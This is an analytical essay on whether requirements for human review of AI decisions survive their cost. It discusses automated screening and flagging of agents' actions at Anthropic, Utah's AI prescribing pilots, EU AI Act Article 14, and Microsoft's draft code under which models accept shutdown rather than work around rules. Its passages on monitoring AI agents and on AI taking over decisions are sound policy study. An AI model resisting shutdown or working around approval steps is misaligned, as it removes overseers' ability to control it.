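People do a small part of the checking, even if the 26% figure is only roughly right. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August, according to KSL. Software screened each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and 凤凰网 reports that about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. If people had to approve more than a billion decisions a month in advance, at five minutes each, they would need over 80 million hours a month,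 or about half a million full-time reviewers.

### Physicians for the first hundred patients

Utah's acne pilot is scheduled to stop requiring physicians' prior approval. The requirement covers only the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks. Physicians then review cases after the fact for at least eight weeks. In the last stage, ABC News reports, they review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the app has referred to a person.

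The price helps to explain the schedule. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month. If two physicians each spent three minutes on a prescription and their time cost $150 an hour, prior approval would cost $15, which is about three months of a patient's payments. Having one physician check a tenth of the prescriptions would cost 75 cents per prescription. (The times and wages are only illustrative.)

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected in a letter to the state that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The early stages do supply some evidence for loosening review later, as Nolla and the state would reply. But a few hundred cases can't reveal much about a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and physicians will see only a tenth of the later cases unless something has visibly gone wrong.

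### Laws that keep people in

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, must design them so that people can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

Most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only supervision. A company could comply even if its system went ahead whenever the supervisor did nothing. The article requires participation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

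None of this has taken effect. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment, which came into force on July 27, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

Professional licensing is older and already in force. The main legal worry about Doctronic, Utah's prescription-renewal system, is that it does things the law reserves for licensed professionals, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Utah dealt with this by agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can change how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry also agrees. A licensing rule can therefore keep a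 doctor in the process for decades and then be relaxed for one company by a signed agreement.

Liability can outlast such a waiver because somebody still has to pay when a patient is harmed. A doctor who might lose a licence or a lawsuit has a reason to read the prescription before signing it. But a company may find it cheaper to pay someone to take the blame than to give that person time to think. Liability can then keep a person signing prescriptions without judging them, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

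### Promises from AI companies

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed this code would leave an invoice unpaid if the person who had to approve it had gone home.

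Microsoft's draft code would make models respect an approval step, but somebody else has to decide whether to require one. Microsoft wasn't yet training models on the draft, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027. A company that writes such a code for itself can also rewrite it if customers prefer a rival whose models interrupt them less.

A public dispute in November 2026 showed how much such promises leave open. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, started the dispute. According to the summary in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), some people inside Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from people. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's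 Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

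All four men said, more or less, that people should stay in charge. Castro separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work and decision-making by themselves. The quarrel was mostly about the first question, so a company could keep every promise its leader made that week and still remove the approval step from all its products.

### Protecting patients or protecting jobs?

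Some requirements should probably be removed. Schulman worried that people would lobby for rules that kept AI out of their occupations, and the dispute over Doctronic shows how hard it can be to tell such a rule from a safety measure.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need changing or the patient may have started another drug. Patients who keep refilling without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. The board also complained that it had learned of the pilot only after launch, and warned against letting financial motives override patient safety. Its members are mostly physicians, and reserving refills for licensed practitioners also protects their profession's income, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

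In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials denied any interest in a company's profits. They pointed out that the system can't start new treatments or handle controlled drugs, and must pass complicated cases to a physician. The state's case for the pilot is that prescription renewals are repetitive work that slows clinics down, and that delegating them could lighten clinicians' workload and make it easier for patients to get their medicine.

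If that is right, keeping the physician involved also harms some patients. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a signature may come to harm, and nobody will record the human oversight requirement as the cause. A fair comparison would count both the bad prescriptions that physicians stop and the patients who go without treatment because of the delay or the price.

The pilots' agreement rates don't measure either of these. When a physician and the AI disagree, the physician may be wrong. Doctronic's agreement improves on this by having reviewers analyse each disagreement and score its risk. The state could go further by following patients' health under each arrangement.

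Such a comparison wouldn't settle every case. A defendant may be entitled to a human judge even if a machine would reach the same verdict. But people who defend a requirement on those grounds should say so, and not claim that it catches errors when it doesn't.

### When a requirement can survive

A company that is free to choose will keep human review as long as

*c* < *r* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of one review, *r* is the chance that the review prevents a mistake, and *L* is what the mistake would cost the company.

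In the $40,000 invoice example, suppose a manager's five-minute review costs $5. If one review in 1,000 stops a payment that would have lost the whole amount, each review saves $40 on average, and the company should keep the manager's review. If the agent improves until only one review in 10,000 stops such a loss, the average saving drops to $4, which is less than the review costs. *r* also depends on what share of the agent's mistakes the manager notices. If the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes and a bored manager notices half as large a share of them, *r* falls by a factor of 20.

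An injury can cost the company much less than it costs the patient. Suppose a physician's check costs $7.50 per prescription and prevents a $20,000 injury once in every 1,000 prescriptions. Each check then prevents an average of $20 in harm. If the company would have to pay only a quarter of the patient's loss, each check saves it $5, which is less than the check costs, so the company will drop it. Making the company pay the full $20,000 would lead it to keep the check, even if no law required one.

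Requirements for human participation are therefore most likely to be kept where decisions are few and slow, mistakes are expensive, and the company that decides also bears the loss. A bank transfer can wait an hour for a person to approve it. A coding agent that takes thousands of small actions a day is much closer to high-frequency trading, where trades can't wait that long.

A useful requirement can survive even when dropping it would save a company money, if competitors have to keep it too. In September 2026, Amodei called for the leading developers to coordinate on slowing down, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if they did. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices. *Anthropic details practical metrics to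 help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify.

Human judgement is much harder to verify than computing power, so a firm could undercut its honest competitors by having people approve decisions without thinking about them. Planting errors to test whether reviewers catch them would help, if the inspector planted them rather than the firm. Competitors in countries outside the agreement wouldn't face the rule, and Gwern expected that some users would always choose agents. But Gwern acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents.

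Customers could also pay extra for a person's involvement, as many do for handmade furniture. This seems most likely to last where the person is part of what they are buying, as with a novelist or a therapist, and less likely for work such as processing invoices. None of these calculations includes the leverage that people lose as more of the economy becomes able to run without them, because no single company bears that loss.
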